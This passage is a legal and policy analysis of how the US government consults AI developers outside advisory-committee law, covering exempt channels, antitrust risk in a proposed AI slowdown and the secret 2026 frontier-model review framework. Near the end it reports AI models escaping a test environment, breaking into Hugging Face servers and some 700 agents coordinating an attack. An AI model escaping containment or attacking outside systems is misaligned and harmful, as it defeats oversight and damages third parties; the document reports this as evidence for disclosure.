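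An AI developer could try the same tactic against a professor who sat on a testing committee and gave paid evidence in lawsuits over chatbots. The developer would probably lose if it sued before the agency adopted a rule, but the agency might still drop the professor rather than spend five years in court.

### How long the cases took

The times below run from the filing of each lawsuit. For cases that judges have not decided, they run to July 2026.

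| Case | Time taken | What the plaintiffs obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Sturgeon scientists | About 2 months; under 10 with the appeal | A ban on using the report |
| Animal care committee | 2 years 8 months | A ruling that the Act applied |
| Sierra Nevada study | Filed 1995, appeal decided 1996 | A ruling that the agency broke the Act |
| Fusion committee | 19 days; reversed in part after 17 months | A declaration and a halt to funding |
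| Cheney energy task force | Almost 4 years | Nothing under the Act |
| Tobacco committee | Over 3 years; reversed after almost 5 | New members, but no lasting judgment |
| AI commission | About 8 months | Public notices, open meetings and records |
| Climate Working Group | Under 6 months | Records and a declaration |
| Vaccine committee | Under a year | Suspended appointments and votes, in a preliminary ruling |
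| DOGE, White House | 18 months, undecided | Nothing |
| DOGE teams in agencies | 16 months, undecided | Some records, through FOIA |

Plaintiffs do best when an agency plainly set up a group of outsiders and the main dispute is over access. They can then expect most of the records, often within a year. They do worst when the group is close to the President or the government can say the members are federal employees. The cases in the table are prominent ones, so they don't show how often agencies comply after a warning letter or how often nobody sues.

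Even a quick victory can come too late to affect the advice. If the five developers finished their draft testing standard in four months, a lawsuit as fast as the climate case would end after the department had the draft. To stop the work in time, critics would have to learn of the meetings early and persuade a judge to act before a full hearing. Both are harder when an agency skips the charter and the public notice.

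A case about the federal dietary guidelines could make lawsuits more useful after an agency has acted on the advice it received. In August 2026 a public health organization asked a court in Washington to order the government to withdraw guidelines it had already issued, according to Law360's *HHS, USDA Must Withdraw Dietary Guidelines, DC Court Told*. It argued that the reviewers had serious conflicts of interest and that officials had chosen them without public oversight. If courts were willing to undo decisions on those grounds, an agency could no longer shield tainted advice from challenge just by acting on it before a judge ruled.

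## Legal ways to consult companies outside the Act

An agency can often get private advice from AI developers without breaking the Act. It can meet the companies separately, sign research agreements with them, hire a contractor or use a power that Congress has exempted from the Act. Some of these channels have their own rules on notice, records or conflicts of interest, but others have almost none. Of these channels, only voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act give the companies a defence under antitrust law, which they may need if officials want competitors to agree on something.

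### Meetings with one company

Any official can meet one-on-one with any company. The company explains what its model can do, or what it dislikes about a draft rule, and in return gets an early hearing and often some idea of what officials are planning. Officials generally don't have to announce the meeting, keep minutes or hear from anyone who disagrees.

The public can still learn a little afterwards. FOIA covers officials' calendars, emails and notes, but its exemption for confidential commercial information will cover much of what a developer says about an unreleased model. Companies that employ lobbyists file quarterly reports listing the agencies they lobbied and the issues, but not the officials they met. The White House office that reviews draft regulations publishes a list of its meetings with people outside government. That list would leave out any meeting held before an agency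 had a draft to send for review, when a developer has the best chance of influencing the regulation.

### Agreements to test models

The Commerce Department's AI testing centre opened as the US AI Safety Institute and was later renamed CAISI, then CAISSI. In August 2024 it signed separate agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release, so that it could test them and suggest safety improvements. In 2026 more companies agreed to similar arrangements covering cybersecurity, misuse and other national security risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. The newspaper expected officials' reviews to affect how and when models came out, although officials were not blocking releases.

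These agreements fall outside the Act because each involves a single company and the centre asks for a model to test rather than for advice. The company gives up some secrecy and gets free testing by people who may know about threats the company does not.

The centre does not have to publish its results. In November 2024, it and its British counterpart published a joint report on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four weeks after Anthropic released the model. The report gave readers evidence from outside the company, but too late for them to object to the release.

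The centre also has a consortium, which began in February 2024 with more than 200 companies, universities and other organizations working on ways to measure and test AI. Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract for joint work with a federal laboratory. The law governing these contracts forbids the government from disclosing a member's trade secrets and allows a laboratory to keep some joint results confidential for up to five years.

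The consortium looks more like an advisory committee than the separate agreements do, because the government assembled it and its members work together. The centre can argue that the members do research rather than give advice. After *Heartwood*, that argument would be weaker if a few developers drafted the centre's testing guidance.

Testing agreements are better at protecting against capture than at providing openness or balance, but the protection is limited because companies grant access voluntarily. A company that dislikes one report can hand over its next model late or not at all.

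### Committees at the Department of Homeland Security

Section 871 of the Homeland Security Act of 2002 lets the secretary of homeland security create advisory committees and exempt them from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The secretary must publish a notice of each exempt committee's creation, purpose and membership. The committee ends after two years unless the secretary extends it in writing. Section 871 does not require open meetings, published papers or a balanced membership.

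Special government employees on an exempt committee can still get the conflict-of-interest waiver for committee members, so the department would not face the Pentagon's dilemma over Project Meridian.

In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the secretary of homeland security to set up an AI Safety and Security Board under section 871. The order made the board eligible for exemption from the Act but let the secretary decide whether to exempt it. Alejandro Mayorkas, then the secretary, named 22 members in April 2024, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. He also chose civil rights leaders, academics and elected officials, so the board was more varied than section 871 required.

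That November the department published a framework, developed with the board, on who should be responsible for AI safety in services such as power and water. On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order, and the department's acting secretary dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board's.

The longest-running use of section 871 was the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which the department created in 2006. It let officials and the owners of banks, power grids, hospitals and other essential services discuss weaknesses in private and reach joint recommendations. Companies were more willing to describe a security hole in a closed meeting than in an open one. Secretary Kristi Noem ended the council in March 2025. By early 2026 the department was preparing a replacement called ANCHOR, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational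 Resilience. If the new group gave officials collective advice, its private discussions would need the same exemption or another legal basis.

A section 871 committee would suit talks about attacks on essential services, but the secretary can exempt a committee on almost any subject within the department's work. If five developers used such a committee to oppose a testing rule, outsiders would know very little beyond the developers' names and the committee's purpose.

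### Contractors and the National Academies

An agency can pay a contractor to collect companies' views. Under *Byrd*, the Act does not apply to the contractor's panel if the agency neither established nor controls it. Developers give the contractor information or opinions, sometimes for a fee, and the contractor sends the agency a report. The public can usually find the contractor's name and the contract's value in federal spending records, and can use FOIA to request whatever the agency holds.

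Procurement rules deal with conflicts of interest at the contractor. For example, they are meant to stop a firm from evaluating its own products for the government. They do much less about conflicts of interest among members of the panel it convenes. Unless the contract said otherwise, a consultancy with no stake in AI could follow the rules and still invite only people who work for developers.

Congress has dealt with the National Academy of Sciences separately. Within a year of the 1997 ruling that the Act covered the academy's committees, Congress exempted them and gave them a section of their own. Any agency can commission a study. It can't use the resulting advice if it managed or controlled the committee, and the academy must follow several rules:

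- It publishes the names and biographies of proposed members and invites comments on them.
- It appoints nobody with a relevant conflict of interest unless it decides that the conflict is unavoidable and discloses it.
- It chooses a membership that it judges to be fairly balanced.
- It opens the meetings at which the committee gathers evidence, with exceptions for confidential material.
- It may deliberate in private, but publishes a short summary of each closed meeting.
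- It publishes the final report, or a shortened version if parts are secret.

These rules serve most of the Act's purposes. They look stricter than the Act on the use of advice, because Congress wrote the ban into the statute instead of leaving the remedy to judges. The public mainly loses the chance to watch the committee argue over its conclusions. The main drawback for AI policy is time, because academy studies often take more than a year and officials may have only weeks to decide what to do about a new model.

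### Congress

The Act covers advice to the executive branch, so members of Congress can consult whomever they like. In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues held nine private AI forums. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, came to the first, along with union leaders, civil rights advocates and researchers. More than 150 people took part in the series, and the organizers published many of their written statements.

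The forums included critics of the industry, but the public could not hear how senators or executives answered them, or obtain records through FOIA, which does not apply to Congress. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, objected to inviting the largest technology companies to advise senators in private. In May 2024 the four organizers issued a policy roadmap that backed $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research, the figure that Eric Schmidt's commission had proposed in 2021. The forums may not have been the source of this recommendation, since the figure predated them, but outsiders could not follow the discussions closely enough to tell.

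### The lawsuit over an AI slowdown

Even if a meeting falls outside the Act, competitors who discuss safety there can break antitrust law by agreeing to hold products back. An official's presence does not necessarily protect them.

In July 2026 senior staff at several developers signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories asked for government help in building tools to slow AI development if necessary. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on a slower pace. He suggested that the government mediate or at least allow such talks, and said it would have to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for some of them. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, soon confirmed that the company had been working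 with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) writes that the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* accuse the companies of agreeing to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition. They want an injunction and triple damages. They have no internal documents or secret witnesses, and say the companies made the agreement "in public". They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent.

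According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, and they accept that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. That fits *Noerr*, a 1961 case in which the Supreme Court held that railways did not violate antitrust law by campaigning together for laws that would hurt truckers. Five developers can therefore jointly ask the Commerce Department for a rule that delays dangerous models. They take a much bigger risk if they agree to the delay among themselves while the department considers the request.

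Informal encouragement from officials would not protect companies from antitrust liability. In the 1930s large oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support its price, and argued that government officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), because Congress had set out a procedure for getting immunity and the companies had not used it.

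*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why the companies could lose an antitrust case even if they were sincere about safety. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons for them, and a pause in development could count as an agreement of this kind. In 1978 the Supreme Court also refused to let an engineers' association defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public.

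The risk depends on how the companies design the pause. If each developer decides for itself, there is no agreement to challenge in court, but each has reason to fear that its rivals will not pause. Contracts with a shared auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses, are easier to defend than a direct agreement between developers. Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments and compliance checks, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

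The *Buist* plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Several executives praising the same idea on the same day is weaker evidence of that than a contract with dates and limits. The plaintiffs must also show that subscribers lost something. At the last reported update, on 3 October, the case had barely begun and the court had not certified a class (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation and triple damages.

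### Narrower forms of antitrust cover

Companies already have some antitrust protection, but it is poorly suited to a slowdown. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a law on joint research limits damages and guarantees that courts will weigh a project's benefits, but excludes agreements that restrict output. Another law lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. It could cover a warning that hackers were misusing a model, but perhaps not research on a model that deceives its own developers. A stopgap keeps that law in force only until 11 December 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

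A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented *Buist*.

Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption for AI safety but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

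### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on mobilizing industry, offers companies the fullest protection. It exempts the consultations from the Act and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. In exchange, officials have to start the process, run it and supervise what follows. The procedure, set out in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, has several stages:

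1. The President finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or its preparedness programmes. The President can delegate the work to an official whom the Senate has confirmed.
2. That official, known as the sponsor, normally consults the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at least ten days before approaching companies, and needs the Attorney General's approval to go ahead.
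3. The sponsor announces each drafting meeting at least seven days ahead and chairs it. Representatives of the Attorney General and the FTC attend, and someone makes a verbatim transcript.
4. The sponsor certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress. The Attorney General must then find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve its purpose, and publish that finding.
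5. The agreement lasts five years and officials can renew it. The companies may add plans of action, which say how they will carry it out and need the same approvals.

Interested people can attend the drafting meetings and submit written views unless the sponsor closes a meeting on Sunshine Act grounds. The older general rules for these agreements, *Voluntary Agreements Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950* (Code of Federal Regulations, 1981), are stricter and let a sponsor exclude the public only to protect classified information, information that another statute keeps secret, or confidential business information. A sponsor may also meet one participant alone to exchange information, but must promptly send a copy to the Attorney General, the FTC and the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

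Once the agreement takes effect, a federal employee attends every meeting held to carry it out. The companies must keep their records and let officials inspect them. The Attorney General and the FTC monitor the agreement for harm to competition. Either the Attorney General or the sponsor can end it at any time, but must first consult the other and the FTC.

The antitrust defence applies to civil and criminal cases under federal and state law. A company relying on it must prove that it followed the rules and stayed within the agreement, and that the government actively supervised the arrangement. The defence fails if the other side shows that the company acted in order to violate antitrust law.

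Until 2009, the exemption from the Act covered only activity under an approved agreement. Congress then extended it to the consultations that come before an agreement. The replacement rules are stricter than the Act in some respects. They require a transcript and the attendance of a competition official, while an advisory committee needs only minutes and no such official. Unlike the Act, section 708 itself also gives a person who is refused a transcript the right to sue, and the government then has to justify withholding it.

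The main safeguard lost outside the Act is balance. Participants have to be reasonably representative of their industry, but the sponsor doesn't have to include a critic of it. Critics can comment on a draft or attend an open meeting, but they have no say in the result. The conflict-of-interest rules for special government employees also don't apply to the companies' representatives.

The government has used the procedure recently. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to seek voluntary agreements with nuclear fuel companies. The department first issued its own rules for such agreements, then published a draft for comment in November. The Justice Department's finding appeared in the Federal Register (2025) on 19 December, almost seven months after Trump's order. Findings on a revised agreement and on the plans of action followed in April 2026. A second attempt in another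 industry might go faster, but seven months is slow for officials worried about a model due out next month.

It is less clear whether section 708 could cover an AI slowdown. The FTC describes these agreements as a way to solve production and distribution problems, and the nuclear consortium exists to secure more fuel, whereas a slowdown would limit supply. The wording may still be broad enough, because in 2009 Congress removed language about expanding supply and left the general aim of providing for the national defence. An agreement to share warnings about models that can break into military networks would fit more easily than a promise to stop training them.

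Amodei wanted a waiver for talks that the government need not join, but section 708 requires officials to chair the talks and requires supervision throughout. The section also would not help the companies in *Buist*, because its defence covers only agreements that the President initiated.

The larger obstacle is political, because the officials who would have to approve an agreement have been hostile to the idea. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that in September FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted companies were sincere in seeking both safety rules and antitrust exemptions. A month later the administration called the companies' approaches to Congress and regulators "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hawley told a Senate hearing that he would never agree to an exemption.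 Their suspicion is reasonable, since a slowdown among the leading companies could also protect them from competing with one another. But section 708 was written with that danger in mind, and it gives competition officials more control than they would have over private talks.

### How the channels compare

In the table, antitrust protection means protection for agreements among the companies. Joint requests to the government are generally lawful in every channel.

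| Channel | Notice | Records | Balance | Conflict rules for outsiders | Antitrust protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting with one company | Usually none | Available under FOIA, with exemptions | Not required | None | None |
| Model-testing agreement | None required | Results published if the centre chooses | Not required | None specific to advice | None |
| Testing consortium | Public call for members | Some results confidential for up to five years | Not required | Terms of the research agreement | None |
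| Exempt Homeland Security committee | Creation, purpose and members | Available under FOIA, with exemptions | Secretary's choice | Depend on members' status; waivers possible | None |
| Contractor's panel | None required | Contract details; FOIA for what the agency holds | Only if the contract requires it | Mainly cover the contractor | None |
| National Academies committee | Proposed members and evidence meetings | Final report and summaries of closed meetings | Required, as the academy judges it | Conflicts barred unless unavoidable and disclosed | None |
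| Private congressional forum | None required | Outside FOIA | Organizers' choice | None | None |
| Section 708 agreement | Seven days for drafting meetings | Verbatim transcripts of drafting meetings, with exemptions | Representative of the industry | None for company representatives | Defence under federal and state law |

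## The closed consultations on frontier AI of 2026

In 2026 the US government set up a system for examining frontier models before release and worked out the terms mostly in private talks with the companies that build them. The talks ranged from negotiations with a single developer to a White House briefing for a selected group. Under the tests described earlier, even the briefing probably did not make the companies an advisory committee. Some of the companies now know the rules, which the public has not seen.

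### The order withdrawn in May

In May President Trump withdrew a draft executive order on AI security. News reports described calls from company leaders at about the same time. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* contains the draft's text. Parts of the draft appear almost word for word in the order Trump signed in June. Both versions call for better security tools for rural hospitals and community banks, and for a clearinghouse where companies and officials would share software flaws.

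The review of new models changed much more. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* reports that a mandatory 90-day review became a voluntary 30-day window. The legal publisher Mondaq also describes an earlier plan for a 90-day review, but does not call it mandatory. The shorter period is therefore better established than the change from mandatory to voluntary review.

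Either change would have pleased a developer in a hurry to release a model. The charge of capture depends heavily on whether the callers asked for these changes, and a report that calls took place is not enough to establish whether they did.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to produce two things:

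- a classified benchmarking process, to measure how well models can carry out advanced cyber operations and to set the threshold above which one becomes a "covered frontier model";
- a voluntary framework, designed "with AI developers", through which a company can ask whether its model is covered, give the government early access and help choose other early users.

The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. It requires confidentiality and nondisclosure terms when a company hands over a model, but those terms protect the model rather than the rules for reviewing it. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate.

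The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models are covered. The Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency lead the work on the framework. The Commerce Department, which houses the AI testing centre, has only a consulting role. Outside the government, the order gives only developers a part in the design. It gives none to independent researchers, or to the hospitals and banks it is partly meant to protect.

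The 30 days in the order run up to the day a company plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", such as firms that run essential services. News accounts usually describe the period as a review before public release, but the public may get the model later than those partners do.

Nobody has to take part, and the order states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing or clearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the voluntary process could leave gaps if major developers decline, if officials define covered models too narrowly or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that collecting sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems would create a target for attackers.

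### Decisions before the framework existed

Officials began controlling access to models well before they finished the framework. On 12 June the Commerce Department's export-control bureau sent Anthropic a directive, and within 90 minutes the company responded by suspending worldwide access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In a lawsuit filed that September, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, alleged that the bureau had relied on an export-control power that nobody had previously used to control access to an AI model.

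Officials first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 only to organizations they had designated as trusted partners, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the government had worked on strengthening the models' security in the meantime.

OpenAI agreed in late June to limit its newest models to partners the government had vetted. It released GPT-5.6 on 9 July after working closely with officials. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to a cybersecurity model. Each company was negotiating over a product it wanted to sell, and no published rule set out what officials were entitled to ask for.

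On 14 July the White House announced GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump's order had called for. The press release did not identify the participating companies, their terms or the programme's legal authority. Five Democratic senators later wrote to the administration about its "opaque" standards for judging a model's risk, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026).

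### The briefing of 4 August

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete. The official would not describe its contents, and reportedly said that just because things were unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

The next day the White House went over the framework with industry. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* describes staff-level meetings that included people from Nvidia. Forlini's sources said Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic also took part. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google was there too.

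The accounts differ on whether smaller companies attended. Forlini's sources said a variety of them did, while one of Nolan's said only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. The news site Semafor later reported that smaller and open-source developers had generally been excluded. Since Axios refers to more than one meeting, some small companies may have attended one but not another. No attendance list is public, so the best-supported conclusion is that the largest developers attended and many others did not.

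It is also unclear how much the guests could still change. Forlini describes a meeting to review the current draft, but Axios calls the framework "recently completed". A government list of records released in October dates the text to 31 July, which supports Axios's account. If that version was final, the companies were there on 4 August to hear the terms, and any help they gave in designing them came in June and July. Much less is known about those two months than about the briefing.

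News reports give the following outline of the terms:

- The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but does not define either condition clearly.
- It leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.
- Companies submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, for up to 30 days.
- The government keeps the model in a secure environment, logs access to it and has officials from several agencies carry out the review.
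- Employees face limits on using the model during that time.

Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) interprets the limits on employees as applying to the developer's own staff. Such limits would be a serious burden, because companies use unreleased models in their own research. They would also address the risk of a dangerous model doing harm inside the company that built it, which a review of public releases can miss.

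The exclusion of open models is harder to explain from the order, which defines coverage by a model's capabilities and does not mention whether people can download it. If the reports are right, officials must therefore have added the distinction while designing the framework. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, favours open models and had met Trump and the commerce secretary the week before the briefing, but the timing does not show that he asked for the exclusion. By 5 August the administration was already considering including open models, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026).

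### Complaints from outside the room

Smaller and open-source developers feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models. Some companies working with open models did not know whether they could submit one. Others saw an advantage in staying outside the framework, because a company trying to catch up would face fewer delays. Both effects are plausible, so the exclusion does not clearly favour the largest closed developers.

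The secrecy more clearly favours the invited companies, because they know the terms and can plan their security, staffing and launch dates around a review. Uninvited rivals have to guess, and may get even basic points wrong, such as whether their own employees can keep using the model.

Some critics objected to the arrangement itself as well as its secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more burdensome than the Biden administration's policy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works".

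Twenty-eight organizations sent Trump a letter on 9 September asking him to publish the framework. The Center for Democracy and Technology and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led the letter, and the signatories ranged from the conservative group Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen. They argued that the government had a "fundamental responsibility" to share the parameters of its reviews (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). They also warned that secrecy could entrench the most powerful companies.

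The letter is useful as evidence because its signatories disagree about how strictly the government should regulate AI, yet none of them could judge the rules without seeing them. It is not evidence that the framework is too weak or too strong.

### The lawsuit for the framework

On 7 August, Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests for the text to the White House science office, the Treasury, the export-control bureau and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy from within the White House. It asked them to expedite the requests. The cyber director's office replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources", according to a declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026).

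The group sued on 1 September in federal court in Washington. It said it wanted the framework's text, the names of participants, the terms on which they took part and the legal authority for the programme, but not the classified benchmark or threshold. It also sought the equivalent records for GOLD EAGLE.

Its lawyers argued that a normal FOIA timetable would make the records useless, because developers release new frontier models every few weeks or months. California's legislature was also about to vote on AI standards without knowing what the federal government already required. GOLD EAGLE depends on the law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats, which was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress extended it.

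In mid-September the two sides agreed to narrow the request. The government answered on 30 October. The four agencies had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's letter and index, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reports the refusal.

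| Records withheld | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The exemptions cover national security (1), information that another statute keeps secret (3), confidential commercial information (4) and privileged government communications (5). The index lists no record of the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. No ruling on the exemptions had been reported by early November.

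The national security claim for the framework is the most surprising. Exemption 1 covers only properly classified information, but the order did not classify the framework, and a White House official had reportedly called it unclassified in August. The seven pages may contain details of the classified threshold, or officials may have classified the text later. Either way, the government would still have to explain why it could not release the rest. It told Protect Democracy that no part of any record could reasonably be separated and disclosed, but some of the framework presumably repeats terms that Trump published in June.

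The other grounds also have weaknesses. For exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law protects threat information that companies share with officials, so it fits a warning from a developer better than a policy that officials wrote. Exemption 5 is hard to apply because the White House presented the framework to outside companies. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to extend that exemption to papers that Native American tribes had sent the Interior Department to support their own water claims. Companies consulting on rules for their own products have a comparable stake, although the government wrote the framework.

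The government has a stronger case for withholding the messages about trusted partners. It says it drew the partners from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes. A developer has good reason to hide its customers from rivals, and hackers could use a published list to identify organizations that had early copies of, or access to, a powerful model.

The earliest message dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework's text, so officials were clearing early users before they had finished the rules for choosing them. The description of the messages also suggests that developers supplied the candidates. An organization that was not already a developer's customer may have had little chance of early access, however much it needed the model to defend itself.

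### The autumn meetings and the testing centre

Company chief executives held a roundtable on 29 September, the date of a document called the Joint Commitment. Outsiders can hold the companies to a public promise, but its effect depends on who made it and to whom. If each company made its own promise to the government, the arrangement resembles the separate testing agreements described earlier. If competitors promised one another to delay or limit their products, they would face the antitrust problem that the *Buist* plaintiffs raise. A commitment by chief executives does not replace the framework, whose text stayed secret after the roundtable.

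The government can best avoid relying on the companies' word by testing models itself. That protection depends on the testers' independence, and staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre have reportedly answered informally to the White House. If so, they could still catch a developer that exaggerated its safeguards, but they would find it harder to report a serious danger in a model that the White House wanted released, or to clear a model made by a company it disliked.

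An informal reporting line is also difficult for outsiders to check. An official who formally directs the centre leaves records of instructions and decisions that people can request under FOIA. If a White House adviser gives instructions by phone, the centre's staff might follow them without anyone recording the call or whose decision it was.

According to a summary on Digg, The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found in cryptography, which protects most private communication and online payments. In their joint statement of 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone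 develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

This exchange gives an unusually clear case for some secrecy, because publishing a new way to break an encryption system before anyone can replace it could expose everyone who uses it. But the NSA also collects intelligence by breaking codes, so it has its own interest in who learns of a weakness and when. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepted the need for careful disclosure and argued against slowing the research, because discoveries will not stay within one country or a few companies.

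### The case for capture

The events of 2026 can be read as capture, as justified secrecy or as government pressure on the companies. The case for capture starts with the changes after May. The planned review shrank from 90 days to 30, Trump told officials to design the framework with the companies it would cover, and the largest of those companies learned the terms before their rivals.

These facts alone do not meet Carpenter and Moss's test, which also requires a defined public interest and evidence that the industry caused the change. No statute on reviewing frontier models defines that interest. The stated purpose of Trump's order is to promote innovation and security together, but a President can rewrite an order's purpose along with its terms.

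The reported calls may have led the administration to choose a light system, but it needed little persuading. Trump boasted in the order that he had refused to hold back AI with "overly burdensome regulation", and he had revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. Company leaders may have changed his mind about the May draft, or he may have disliked it before they objected.

Developers also faced restrictions that captured officials would probably have spared them. Anthropic lost the worldwide market for its newest models for more than two weeks, and OpenAI had to limit its customers. The reported restrictions on employees' access would hurt any frontier developer. The strongest remaining evidence of capture is that the companies knew terms their competitors did not, and that their customer lists shaped who got early access. This falls short of showing that the companies wrote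 the rules, but the customer lists come close to information capture, since officials were choosing among candidates the developers had supplied.

### The case for secrecy

A government testing whether a model can break into power grids has good reason to keep its test questions secret. A developer that knew them could train its model to pass, and an attacker could look for abilities the tests missed. Officials have reportedly defended the framework's secrecy on national security grounds and said the document was still changing.

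These arguments apply to some parts of the programme better than others. Publishing the benchmark would probably damage it, but publishing the length of a review, the agencies that conduct it or how a company can appeal would reveal very little to an attacker. The argument that the document was still changing is also weak, because agencies routinely publish drafts for comment, and comments are most useful while officials can still revise the text.

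By contrast, OpenAI publicly disclosed details of a serious security failure. In July its models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page account of the failure. The same day two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, described how about 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on a message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Protect Democracy's lawyers cite the reports as examples of the prompt disclosure that AI safety work needs.

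The comparison isn't exact, since a company can choose to publish its own failure, while officials may hold several companies' secrets. But OpenAI's account of a break-in does show that people can explain a dangerous incident in detail without publishing everything an attacker would want. The government has so far published less about its ordinary review procedure than OpenAI did about the break-in.

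### The case for government pressure

Companies may meet officials in private because they fear the consequences of staying away. The best evidence for this is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon earlier in the year.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. At a meeting on 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

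Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

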